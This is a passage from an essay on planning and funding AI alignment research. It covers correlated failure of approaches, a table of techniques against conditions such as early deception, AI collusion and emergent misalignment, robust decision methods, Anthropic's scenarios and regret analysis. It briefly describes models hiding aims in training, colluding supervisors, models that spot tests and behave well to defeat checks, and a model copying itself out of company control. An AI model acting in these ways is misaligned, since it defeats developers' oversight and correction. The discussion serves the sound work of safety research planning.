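Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption, for instance that checking an AI system's work is much easier than doing the work. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 20% chance, and if it is false, none of them can work. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now

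0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 45%.

If five approaches rest on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, each group has a 34% chance of producing a success. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 56%.

| Separate assumptions | Approaches resting on each | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45% |
| 2 | 5 | 56% |
| 5 | 2 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |

More than half of the possible gain comes from adding a second assumption. Funding more approaches that share a single assumption is a poor substitute. Doubling their number to 20 gives only a 49% chance of success, and no number of them can raise it above 50%. An eleventh approach of the same kind adds 1.1 percentage points, and an unrelated approach with just a 2% chance of working adds as much. A funder may therefore do better with a weak but different project than with another strong one of the same kind.

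The funder can also support work to make the approaches less dependent on the assumption. If that work made the ten approaches viable in a fifth of the cases where the assumption is false, the chance of success would rise from 45% to 54%. Adding more approaches of the same kind could never raise it above 50%.

These figures are for approaches that actually work, but a planner can see only which ones appear to work. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that trusting an approach that will fail is far worse than overlooking one that would have worked. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) Suppose a test passes every approach that works and one in ten of those that don't. With ten independent approaches, there is a 61% chance that at least one failing approach will pass.

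Worley's remedy is to rely on as few doubtful assumptions as possible. A funder can still explore many approaches, as long as developers demand much stronger evidence before relying on any of them. The funder then has to reserve some money for checking apparent successes.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

The shared assumption was obvious in the invented example, but for real techniques someone has to work it out. Dung and Mai (2025) tried to do this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, judging whether each of seven techniques could fail under each of seven conditions.

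Defence in depth is the practice of stacking safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

Debate is one of the seven techniques. The others are:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer.
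- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn more than the supervisor knows.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.
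- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined work and repeats the process.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the technique may fail under that condition.

| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
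| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

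An alignment approach can be expensive, and it can also make an AI perform worse. Companies already use human and AI feedback because it improves their products, and Dung and Mai think developers could add weak-to-strong training and representation engineering with little expense or loss of performance. Debate needs several AIs, many rounds and a human judge, though a trained model might replace the judge. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future. Amplification needs a person to split up every task.

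The second condition covers extreme capabilities and sudden jumps in capability. People can't rate work far beyond their own ability, and an AI supervisor may be too weak if the next model jumps ahead of it. As debaters become more capable, a judge will at some point be unable to follow them, just as gorillas couldn't follow a debate between humans. Dung and Mai exempt representation engineering from this condition because it acts on the internal causes of behaviour, and amplification because people control which skills the system learns.

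Early deception means that a model learns to hide its aims near the start of training. It could then behave well for its raters, or mislead researchers who later examine its internals. In a debate, the opponent can expose the deception, and formal results suggest that honest strategies can win. A system without goals, such as Scientist AI, arguably cannot be deceptive in this sense.

Collusion is a danger when AIs supervise or argue with one another, so it doesn't affect human feedback or representation engineering. Collusion might affect Scientist AI if developers used that AI to guard another system.

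Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways. Experimenters have produced it in models trained with human feedback. Dung and Mai see no reason why AI feedback, weak-to-strong training or debate would prevent it. Representation engineering might suppress the internal patterns behind it, and the other two techniques they examine avoid the kind of pretraining in which those patterns form.

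The three feedback methods and debate all rely on work being easier to check than to do. Every technique except Scientist AI depends on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. Representation engineering carries the risk that training will teach a model to deceive more effectively.

The cheap feedback methods are the most likely to fail together. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven failure conditions, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong training also share a sixth. They overlap because all three are variations on the way developers already train models. A company that combined them would have much less protection than the number of safeguards suggests.

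Dung and Mai therefore recommend that public programmes consider funding Scientist AI and amplification, which avoid most of the failure conditions but are too costly for companies that fear falling behind. Of the two, they prefer Scientist AI, because it doesn't depend on human labour and has no obvious ceiling on performance. They think AI companies should study how to combine debate with representation engineering, because together these avoid every condition except bad generalisation, if the two are compatible. They would prioritise research on generalisation, because bad generalisation affects six of the seven techniques. They also want governments to make developers more willing to pay for safety.

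The cells are Dung and Mai's own judgements, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text is also less favourable than their table in three places. They write that amplification may suffer from deception and collusion, and they count capability jumps as a weakness of Scientist AI. Changing the table to match would give amplification four weaknesses instead of two, which makes it look worse than representation engineering. A "yes" also means only that the chance of failure isn't negligible, so counting the "yes" cells gives a remote danger the same weight as a likely one.

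The overlap among the three feedback methods is more secure, because none of the disputed cells concerns them and the reason they overlap is clear. The case for combining debate with representation engineering is weaker, because it relies on debate exposing deception in practice, which Dung and Mai say nobody has shown.

### Safeguards and research projects

Dung and Mai ask whether installed safeguards will fail together. A funder needs to know whether research projects will fail together, and the answers to these two questions can differ.

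Scientist AI and amplification would make a good pair of safeguards according to this table, because cost is their only shared weakness. As research projects, however, they could easily fail together. If developers refuse to pay for safety, both teams may build something that works but that nobody uses. A funder who backs both should count them as one family in this respect, and might spend some of the money on making either one cheaper.

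Compatibility between approaches matters less to a funder than to a developer. Developers can protect a system with both debate and representation engineering only if the two can be used together, but research on each is worth funding even if they turn out to be incompatible.

The table also leaves out most of the ways research can fail. A team may run out of money, lose its best people or pursue a wrong theory. Human feedback has already succeeded as a research project, in that developers use it every day. The remaining uncertainty is how far it will work, and a funder learns more about that from tests than from supporting another version.

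### Where the effort goes

No public record shows how alignment effort is divided worldwide. The best recent estimates come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers about 70 research agendas in the year to 30 November 2025. These are some of its rough figures for full-time staff.

| Agenda | What the researchers do | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training or steering their output | More than 500 |
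| Reverse engineering | Work out how a model computes its answers | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Block or monitor harmful output from a finished model | More than 100 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into simple features | 50–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 |

Many of the 500 work on ordinary product training, so not all of them are trying to solve alignment. But the largest group works in the family of approaches where Dung and Mai found the most overlap.

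Arb Research lists about a dozen assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that progress will be fairly smooth, that a model can't easily deceive people without practice, and that training for what developers want will also prevent what they don't want. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website gives the same list in two 2025 entries, *Inoculation prompting*, on asking for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't spread, and *Inference-time*, on steering a model's internal activity while it runs. Counting these as two separate approaches would overstate the variety. But the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so they may have applied one list to the whole category without examining each method closely.

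Much less work has appeared on the techniques Dung and Mai recommend. The original post, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding, six on debate and two on Scientist AI. These counts are a crude measure of effort, and one commenter found that the post listed three real works under invented titles.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts research agendas by the problem they would help to solve. It lists 29 that would help with goals that generalise badly to new situations, and another 26 that address the danger that a superintelligent system could fool its supervisors. Only six deal with systems that resist correction, and none deals with plans too complex for people to understand.

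Public money has gone to a wider range of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international programme whose partners include governments, charities and AI companies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme received more than 800 applications and chose 60 projects, including a Scientist AI project, in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. Total funding is £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 per project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects joined in February 2026, with up to $165,000 a year each.

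AISI judged the first applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. These are sensible criteria for a single project, but none of them covers whether that project would fail along with the others. Including several disciplines helps only if they bring different assumptions. An economist and a mathematician may both assume, for example, that a system's behaviour in training shows what it will do later. AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that a similar round is unlikely in 2026, so the programme may also be hard to build on.

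A funder should look at the whole field's portfolio before its own. With 500 people already working on one family of approaches, a small foundation that divides its money evenly among all approaches will mostly repeat what others are doing. It could instead put all its money into one neglected approach and still make the field more varied.

Concentration does have advantages, since teams working on similar problems learn from one another. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that a single project is best if the gains from scale are large enough. Some approaches may also be neglected because experts have looked at them and found nothing. The calculation that favoured an unrelated project depended on that project having a 2% chance of success, and a funder who can't tell 2% from zero should pay for a short trial before a large programme.

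### Hidden assumptions and invented odds

These calculations cover only the approaches already listed. In the example of ten approaches that share one assumption, the 45% chance of success leaves a 55% chance that none of them works, but somebody may still think of an eleventh. The calculation can't include that possibility because nobody can say what the new approach would assume.

A planner can group approaches only by the assumptions people have noticed. The figure for two families of five was 56%, but it falls to 45% if both families rest on the same assumption worded differently. Debate and representation engineering look different, yet both might depend on future systems resembling today's neural networks. The planner can ask each team what discovery would make its work useless and then compare the answers. This will expose some of the overlap, though teams can't report assumptions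 they don't know they're making.

The odds are guesses too. Suppose two planners agree that each of the ten approaches has a 10% chance of working and that all ten share one assumption. The first planner thinks the assumption is 90% likely to be true, which gives a 62% chance that at least one approach works. The second thinks it is 20% likely, which gives a 20% chance. Optimists and sceptics about present training methods disagree in much this way. They could agree on the odds for every individual approach and still want very different portfolios.

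## Making a plan that holds up in several possible worlds

If one planner thinks an assumption is 90% likely to be true and another thinks it is 20% likely, they may never find evidence that settles the matter. Policy analysts use the term deep uncertainty for situations where the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Lempert (2025), a researcher at RAND, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions under these conditions. The alternative is to look for a plan that both planners can accept, whichever is right.

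### Robust decision making

Robust decision making tests a plan against many imagined futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts first list the available actions, the things they are unsure about and the outcomes they care about, and then build a model that links the three. The rest goes in steps:

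1. Choose a plan.
2. Run the model in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain values.
3. Find out what the futures in which the plan fails have in common.
4. Revise the plan to deal with them, and run the model again.
5. For the dangers that remain, choose signposts, which are observable events or thresholds that trigger a change prepared in advance.

In an invented example, a funder wants an alignment method to be ready before very capable AI systems arrive. The systems will arrive in 1 to 10 years, and the method needs 1 to 10 years of work at normal speed. Counting only whole years, there are 100 possible futures, few enough to check by hand. In this example, doubling the spending doubles the work done each year.

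The funder compares three plans. In the third, researchers report after two years whether they will finish in time, and the funder doubles spending if they won't.

| Plan | Futures in which it succeeds | Futures in which spending doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Normal spending | 55 | 0 |
| Double from the start | 80 | 100 |
| Double after two years if behind | 71 | 28 |

Doubling only when the signpost appears prevents failure in 16 of the 25 futures where doubling from the start would prevent it, and the funder pays for the doubling in only 28 futures. The third plan still fails in 29 futures, and in all of them the systems arrive within five years. The next revision should therefore deal with early arrival. Real models have too many variables for anyone to spot such a pattern by eye, so analysts use algorithms to search for ranges of values where failures cluster.

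The 55 successes do not mean a 55% chance of success, because nobody has said how likely each future is. The planners can disagree about how likely early arrival is and still agree that it would ruin the plan and that they should spend some money guarding against it.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, which proposes using these methods in AI governance, compares them to preparing for a game of Othello. A player who plans the whole game around the opponent's most likely moves has to improvise after the first surprise. The player could instead test simple strategies on billions of games. They may find that one works until the endgame, start with it, and prepare something else for when the endgame approaches.

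Climate researchers use the approach on a large scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 versions of a model of the economy and the climate, finds the best policy for each, and ranks the 100 policies by how much worse each could turn out than the best choice. This method doesn't require agreement on which version is right. But every version includes cutting emissions, an action that is known to work.

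An alignment planner has no such model. The Othello player knows the rules, and the funder's example assumed a lever by supposing that enough work always produces a method and that doubling the money doubles the progress. The funder could add futures in which none of the listed research succeeds, but every spending plan would fail in those, so the fourth step would not help. Running ten thousand futures instead of a hundred would only repeat the programmer's guesses about what research achieves. The method is more useful for the circumstances around the research, such as how much time remains and whether companies will share their models.

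### Planning from assumptions

Assumption-based planning needs no simulation. RAND developed it for the US Army's long-range planning, after finding that extrapolating trends worked badly in very uncertain times. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from an existing plan and ask what would have to be true for it to work. The method has five steps:

1. List the assumptions about the future that the plan depends on.
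2. Pick out those that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change a great deal without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the planning period.
3. Define signposts that show when an assumption is weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

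In a later book with the same title, Dewar illustrates the last two with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Getting the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. Dewar finds that people usually think of shaping actions more easily.

Suppose a foundation plans to spend three years improving the training of present models. Its list might include these assumptions.

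| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains carry over to more capable models | One recipe does worse on two successive models | Study why some training generalises | Support a team whose method does not need the gains to carry over |
| Companies will give outsiders access to their models | A company refuses or delays a request | Negotiate a three-year agreement now | Learn to run the experiments on models that anyone can download |
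| Very capable systems are more than three years away | AI systems begin to do most alignment research unaided | Little that one foundation can do | Pay grants in yearly stages, so that money can move quickly |

A group could draw up such a table in an afternoon. It suits alignment better than a large simulation does because it exposes weak points without requiring anyone to calculate what research will achieve.

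The signposts are the hardest part. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. The Army had to worry about an enemy deceiving it, but in alignment the system under test could do the deceiving. A model that recognises a test and behaves well can keep the first signpost in the table from appearing, so the planner should avoid relying on one kind of test.

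Evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth, and they suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar offers a few cases, including one from late 2000, when consultants told a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume continued economic growth. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished considering it. The warning was sound, but Dewar advocates the method and chose the example.

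The method also helps less with tentative plans, because they have not yet forced anyone to make hard trade-offs, and many alignment plans are tentative. It cannot make people take seriously the possibility that an assumption will fail. Dewar describes a group of American officers in 1940 who were listing events that might lead to war. One suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed the idea.

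### Anthropic's three scenarios

A planner can also describe a few whole worlds and ask how a plan would do in each. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) did this for alignment. The company thought that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and it divided this range into three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** techniques that existed in 2023, such as training on human feedback, are already largely sufficient.
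- **Intermediate:** a catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic planned a different role for itself in each scenario. In the optimistic scenario, it would speed up beneficial uses of AI and might turn to helping policymakers deal with the structural risks of advanced AI. In the intermediate one, it would find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic one, it would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm". In a slightly less pessimistic scenario, the answer might be to halt AI progress while safety research continued.

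This was the company's view in 2023. Three years later, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported much better training methods but said that aligning superintelligent models was still an unsolved problem, so it remained unclear which scenario was true.

An Anthropic employee, asked on an online forum about the odds of each scenario, declined to give official figures but said that opinions in the company averaged out to a roughly even spread. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". Even so, the company's research at the time focused somewhat more on the optimistic scenarios. The employee argued that work on these could most easily raise the chance of success, say from 20% to 30%. Better techniques can also build on simple ones, and researchers need to have the simple ones before they can study how they fail.

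One critic replied that work suited to an optimistic world can do harm in a pessimistic one. Anthropic builds models near the frontier of capability partly because it thinks safety researchers need to study them. This does little damage if alignment is easy, but it could be disastrous if dangerous abilities appear abruptly. The critic cited a finding that models could hardly add three-digit numbers until a slight increase in size raised their accuracy from about 0% to 80%. A company that cannot predict when arithmetic will appear has little reason to think it can predict when deception will. The critic wanted developers to stop scaling and first work out how GPT-4's abilities had emerged from GPT-3's, and also suspected that spreading the odds evenly across possible worlds lets a company answer any objection by pointing to a different world.

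Another reader described a selection effect. If several developers estimate how hard alignment is, each with some error, those who err towards optimism will see the most reason to go ahead.

Anthropic's staff accepted part of the premise. One of them, answering a separate question about sudden jumps, said abrupt changes in safety were "very possible". This person expected some continuity, because even changes that seemed abrupt had tended to occur over tenfold increases in computing power, but did not claim any confidence in this. *Core views* also acknowledges that safety research might speed up the release of dangerous systems, but argues that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier.

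These answers justify research on the easier scenarios, but they don't fully justify building more capable models for that research. Work that raises the chance of success in one scenario is worthwhile only if it doesn't lower the chance by more in another. But the critic's alternative would work best if every developer stopped, and Anthropic could not make that happen alone. In 2026 another reader, looking back on the exchange, called it a missed opportunity because the next jump in ability would be much harder to describe and study than learning to add.

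A planner using the three scenarios also needs to know which one is real. *Core views* warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist, so warning signs could appear too late. Anthropic responded by assuming that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This rule is sensible, but somebody has to decide in advance what evidence would be sufficient.

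### Comparing regrets

Suppose a funder treats the three scenarios as possible worlds and can choose to refine present methods, seek new ones, or detect failures and produce evidence that would warn the public. The payoffs below are invented. Detection does well in the last world because convincing evidence might stop someone from building a system nobody can control.

| Plan | Present methods suffice | More work is needed | No near solution |
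|---|---|---|---|
| Refine present methods | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Seek new methods | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Detect failure and warn | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given world than the best listed plan for that world. In the first world, refining has a payoff of 8 and seeking new methods has a payoff of 3, so the regret of seeking new methods is 5. A cautious planner can compare plans by their largest regret in any world. The second table also includes two ways of splitting the money, assuming that a plan given a share of the budget produces the same share of its full payoff.

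| Plan | Present methods suffice | More work is needed | No near solution | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Seek | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Detect | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Even three-way split | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Half refine, half detect | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Seeking new methods has the lowest worst-case regret of any single plan, but an even split has a lower one. The best split gives half to refining, half to detecting and nothing to seeking new methods, which has a regret of at least 5 in both extreme worlds.

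The half-and-half split could help two planners who cannot agree on the odds. Suppose an optimist gives the three worlds chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a pessimist gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. The optimist wants to spend everything on refining and expects an average payoff of 5.4 from that, 3.8 from the split and 2.2 from detection. The pessimist wants to spend everything on detection and expects 5.2 from that, 3.3 from the split and 1.4 from refining. If they agree to the split, each gives up some expected payoff to avoid the other's plan, which they consider much worse.

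But a planner who minimises the largest regret ignores how likely each world is. If both planners gave the middle world a 60% chance and the others 20% each, seeking new methods would score 4.4 on average and the split only 3.1. They would then have good reason to reject the split, even though the regret table would be the same. A planner using this rule still has to judge likelihood when deciding which worlds are plausible enough to include, since a single far-fetched world can determine the result.

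The assumption about returns matters too. Splitting the money is better than the table suggests if the first grants in each area produce most of the benefit, and worse if an area needs a large team before it achieves anything.

The funder can also use the table to account for the objections of Anthropic's critics. Suppose refining present methods makes AI more useful, which speeds up its development and causes harm in the last world. If refining's payoff there is −5 instead of 0, its regret rises from 7 to 12. The best split then gives 37% to refining and 63% to detecting, with a largest regret of 4.4. Both sides of the argument about Anthropic could enter their own estimate of that payoff to see how much of their disagreement depends on it.

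### An option missing from the table

Suppose we add a fourth plan that has a payoff of 12 in the last world and no more than the existing plans in the other two. The payoffs of the first three plans stay the same, but their regrets in the last column all rise by 5.

| Plan | Old regret in the last world | New regret in the last world | New largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 7 | 12 | 12 |
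| Seek | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| Detect | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Even three-way split | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Half refine, half detect | 3.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Detection is now the best of the original plans. If the funder could still fund only those three, the best split would put six sevenths of the money into detection and one seventh into refining. The figure of 3.5 limited how far the half-and-half split could fall short of the three plans already considered, but not how badly it could do overall.

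The name of the last world, "No near solution", was also wrong, because it meant only that none of the listed plans would solve the problem soon.

Economists use the word unawareness for not having thought of a possibility at all, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give a theory of how a rational person's beliefs should change when their list of possibilities grows. In this theory, a world specifies which outcome follows from each action, so two actions and two outcomes make four worlds. Adding a third outcome raises the number to nine. Adding a third action instead raises it to eight, because each original world splits in two, one for each outcome the new action could lead to.

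Karni and Vierø also give historical examples. Columbus could not have listed a new continent among the possible outcomes of his voyage. Enrico Fermi's nuclear chain reaction of 1942 was a new action with familiar outcomes, since people already knew about electricity and explosions. People can also discover a new link between a familiar action and a familiar outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. An unlisted approach to alignment would be most like Fermi's case, because researchers know roughly what they want but not what would produce it. What Anthropic's critics feared is closer to the Panama case, where a familiar action caused harm that nobody had linked to it.

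In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, someone who rules out a possibility divides its probability among the others in proportion to their existing probabilities. Karni and Vierø apply the reverse rule when someone discovers a new possibility, taking its probability from the others in proportion to their existing probabilities. Suppose a planner gives three worlds chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, then discovers a fourth and gives it 20%. The first three fall to 40%, 24% and 16%, so the first is still two and a half times as likely as the third.

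This is a reasonable default if the planner learns nothing else about the old worlds from the discovery, but often the planner will. For example, someone who discovers a new way for models to deceive their developers should lose more confidence in "present methods suffice" than in the other two worlds. The planner also has to decide how much probability to give the new world, because the theory doesn't specify it.

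The planner in this theory also believes that their present list is complete, however many surprises they have had. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, correct this by adding a "none of the above" outcome. Their example is a choice between two medicines that might each succeed, fail or have a side effect that nobody can yet describe. The person choosing can give the unknown outcome a probability and a value that reflects how much they fear it or look forward to it. After a discovery, they may expect fewer surprises, as when explorers mapped the Earth and left less of it to discover, or more, as when the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had been able to ask.

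But this extended theory covers unknown outcomes of known actions. Karni and Vierø leave anticipating new actions to future work, and *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that their later extensions also concern new outcomes. An alignment planner therefore cannot use the theory to determine how much to allow for an approach that nobody has invented.

### Leaving room for new approaches

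The planner can still keep some money for new plans that may turn up later. Suppose the funder holds back 20% of the budget and divides the rest equally between refining and detecting. In the last world, committing everything at the start would yield 3.5. Holding the reserve would yield 5.2 if a new plan turns up in time to receive it, and 2.8 if none does and the reserve is wasted. The reserve is worth holding in that world if the chance of such a plan appearing is at least 29%. If the funder can return unused money to the existing projects at half its original value, the required chance falls to 17%.

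Nobody knows how likely the world is in which the reserve proves useful, and in the other two worlds it is mostly a cost. But the funder can limit how much an unused reserve loses. Setting a date for releasing the money, and having projects ready that could use it quickly, makes the reserve cheap enough to justify even with fairly weak hopes of needing it.

The reserve also needs different rules from the main budget. If applicants must choose one of three existing categories, the funder excludes unlisted approaches before anyone reads the proposals. The funder should instead ask applicants which assumption of the current portfolio they reject, and pay for small trials before asking for a full plan. Some reviewers should work outside the listed approaches, since an expert in one of them may score an unfamiliar proposal by how much it resembles their own work.

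Reserved money is more likely to help when people already have ideas that no existing programme will support. It does not produce ideas by itself, and a funder may end up paying for old ones described in new terms.

### Attempts to apply these methods to AI policy

Published work on AI policy has borrowed parts of this approach. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) observes that leading AI companies already use a kind of signpost, since their policies call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of capability. Each company sets its own triggers, and these triggers miss events that do not fit one category of danger. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

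Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in a given scenario. The authority running it could find gaps and conflicts between their plans before a crisis. It might also hold bonds that participants forfeit if they fail to act as promised. Mengesha draws on climate-game experiments in which players stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know where the threshold for disaster lay. AI developers do not know their threshold either, but they could at least learn from the registry how others intend to respond. Mengesha presents the registry as an institutional design and does not test it by simulating futures.

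RAND has run exercises with people instead of a computer model. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a scenario where an AI-generated virus is accidentally released. Girven, a co-author, describes a wider programme of 52 sessions based on nine crisis scenarios, which aims at preparedness rather than prediction. Nine scenarios are far too few to show where a plan would fail across thousands of futures, but participants, unlike a simulation, can suggest responses the designers never listed.

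*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. This is similar in spirit to a robust plan, but it is advice on national strategy, and a funder could not use it to choose between debate and interpretability research.

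*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests building an open model that policy institutes could adapt. Its author had not seen anyone apply the full computational method to AI governance. The model would cover futures that include a blockade of Taiwan, the destruction of chip factories and changes of government. The paper acknowledges two difficulties. Signposts may appear too late when governments and companies keep their progress secret, and institutes that all use the same model may make the same mistakes.

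All these projects concern how governments, companies or policy institutes should respond to what AI does. None of them models how research spending leads to aligned systems. That link is the one an alignment funder most needs, but nobody knows how to specify it. For now, a funder would do better to start with a table of assumptions and use simulation only for questions such as how much time is left for research before very capable systems arrive.

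## Deciding when to drop an approach and try a new one

Some approaches will produce nothing for years, however carefully a funder chooses them. Someone then has to decide whether to keep going, try something new, or return to an abandoned idea. Researchers make a smaller version of this decision every few weeks within a single project.

### Finding out early

*Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends beginning a project with the task that yields the most information per unit of time, which is usually the one most likely to fail. If it does fail, the researcher has wasted no time on the other tasks. Most people instead begin with the parts they already know how to do.

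Suppose a team has an idea for a training method. The team has to write a set of test questions, which will take eight weeks and has a 10% chance of producing nothing useful. It also has to get the method working on a small model, which will take two weeks and has a 40% chance of failing. The project fails if either task fails.

| Order | Calculation | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Questions first | 8 + 0.9 × 2 | 9.8 weeks |
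| Small model first | 2 + 0.6 × 8 | 6.8 weeks |

The team has a 54% chance of completing both tasks whichever it starts with, but starting with the small model saves three weeks on average. The team can find the best order by dividing each task's chance of failure by its duration and starting with the task that has the highest result. The result is 20% a week for the small model and 1.25% a week for the questions.

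The order of tasks should depend on how long each one takes as well as how likely it is to fail. Steinhardt compares a half-hour task that has a 10% chance of failing with a four-hour task that has a 60% chance. The short task should come first because its chance of failure divided by its length is 20% per hour, compared with 15% for the long one. This assumes that the researcher learns of a failure only at the end of a task. If the researcher could discover a failure at any moment, it would be slightly better to start with the four-hour task.

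It is often better to run a quick test of every task before finishing any of them. Steinhardt calls this de-risking and suggests doing it for the whole project first. For example, the team could write twenty questions in a day and see whether people agree on the answers.

A failed experiment may rule out very little of a broad idea. If the idea has a thousand possible implementations, a team that has tried one has ruled out 0.1% of them. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason. He now looks early for a solid argument that an approach cannot work, and he does not count discouragement as one. Alignment researchers seldom have such an argument. They usually have a series of failures with several possible explanations.

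### A bad approach or a hard problem

In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) models a researcher in this position, who starts with no approaches and can invent one at any time at a cost c. Each approach is valid with probability ν₀ and otherwise flawed, and the researcher cannot tell which. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, at an average rate λ that is higher if the problem is easy. The researcher does not know whether the problem is easy or hard, and prefers to succeed sooner.

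Wu first solves the case where the researcher knows the difficulty. After effort K on an approach without success, the chance that the approach is valid is

ν₀e^(−λK) ÷ (ν₀e^(−λK) + 1 − ν₀).

An approach looks steadily less promising as a researcher works on it without success, and only work on that approach changes how promising it looks. The researcher should therefore work on each approach up to a fixed amount of effort, then invent another and never return to the old one, because the old one won't look any better later and each new one starts out as promising as the first. The fixed amount is larger when new approaches take more effort to invent, and smaller when valid ones succeed quickly.

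The best plan changes if the researcher doesn't know the difficulty. Wu proves that the more approaches the researcher has already tried, the more effort each one should receive before the researcher invents another. The older approaches then fall short of the higher threshold, so the researcher goes back to them. At every moment, the researcher works on whichever approaches have received the least effort so far.

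In Wu's example, success is worth 1, and each approach costs 0.1 to invent and has a 75% chance of being valid. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches work twice as fast on the easy version. In the table, A, B and C are the approaches, and the percentages follow from Wu's formulas.

| Time | What the researcher does next | A is valid | B is valid | Problem is hard |
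|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works on A alone | 75% | – | 50% |
| 1.06 | Invents B and works on it alone | 41% | 75% | 60% |
| 2.12 | Divides effort between A and B | 43% | 43% | 69% |
| 2.25 | Invents C and works on it alone | 42% | 42% | 69% |

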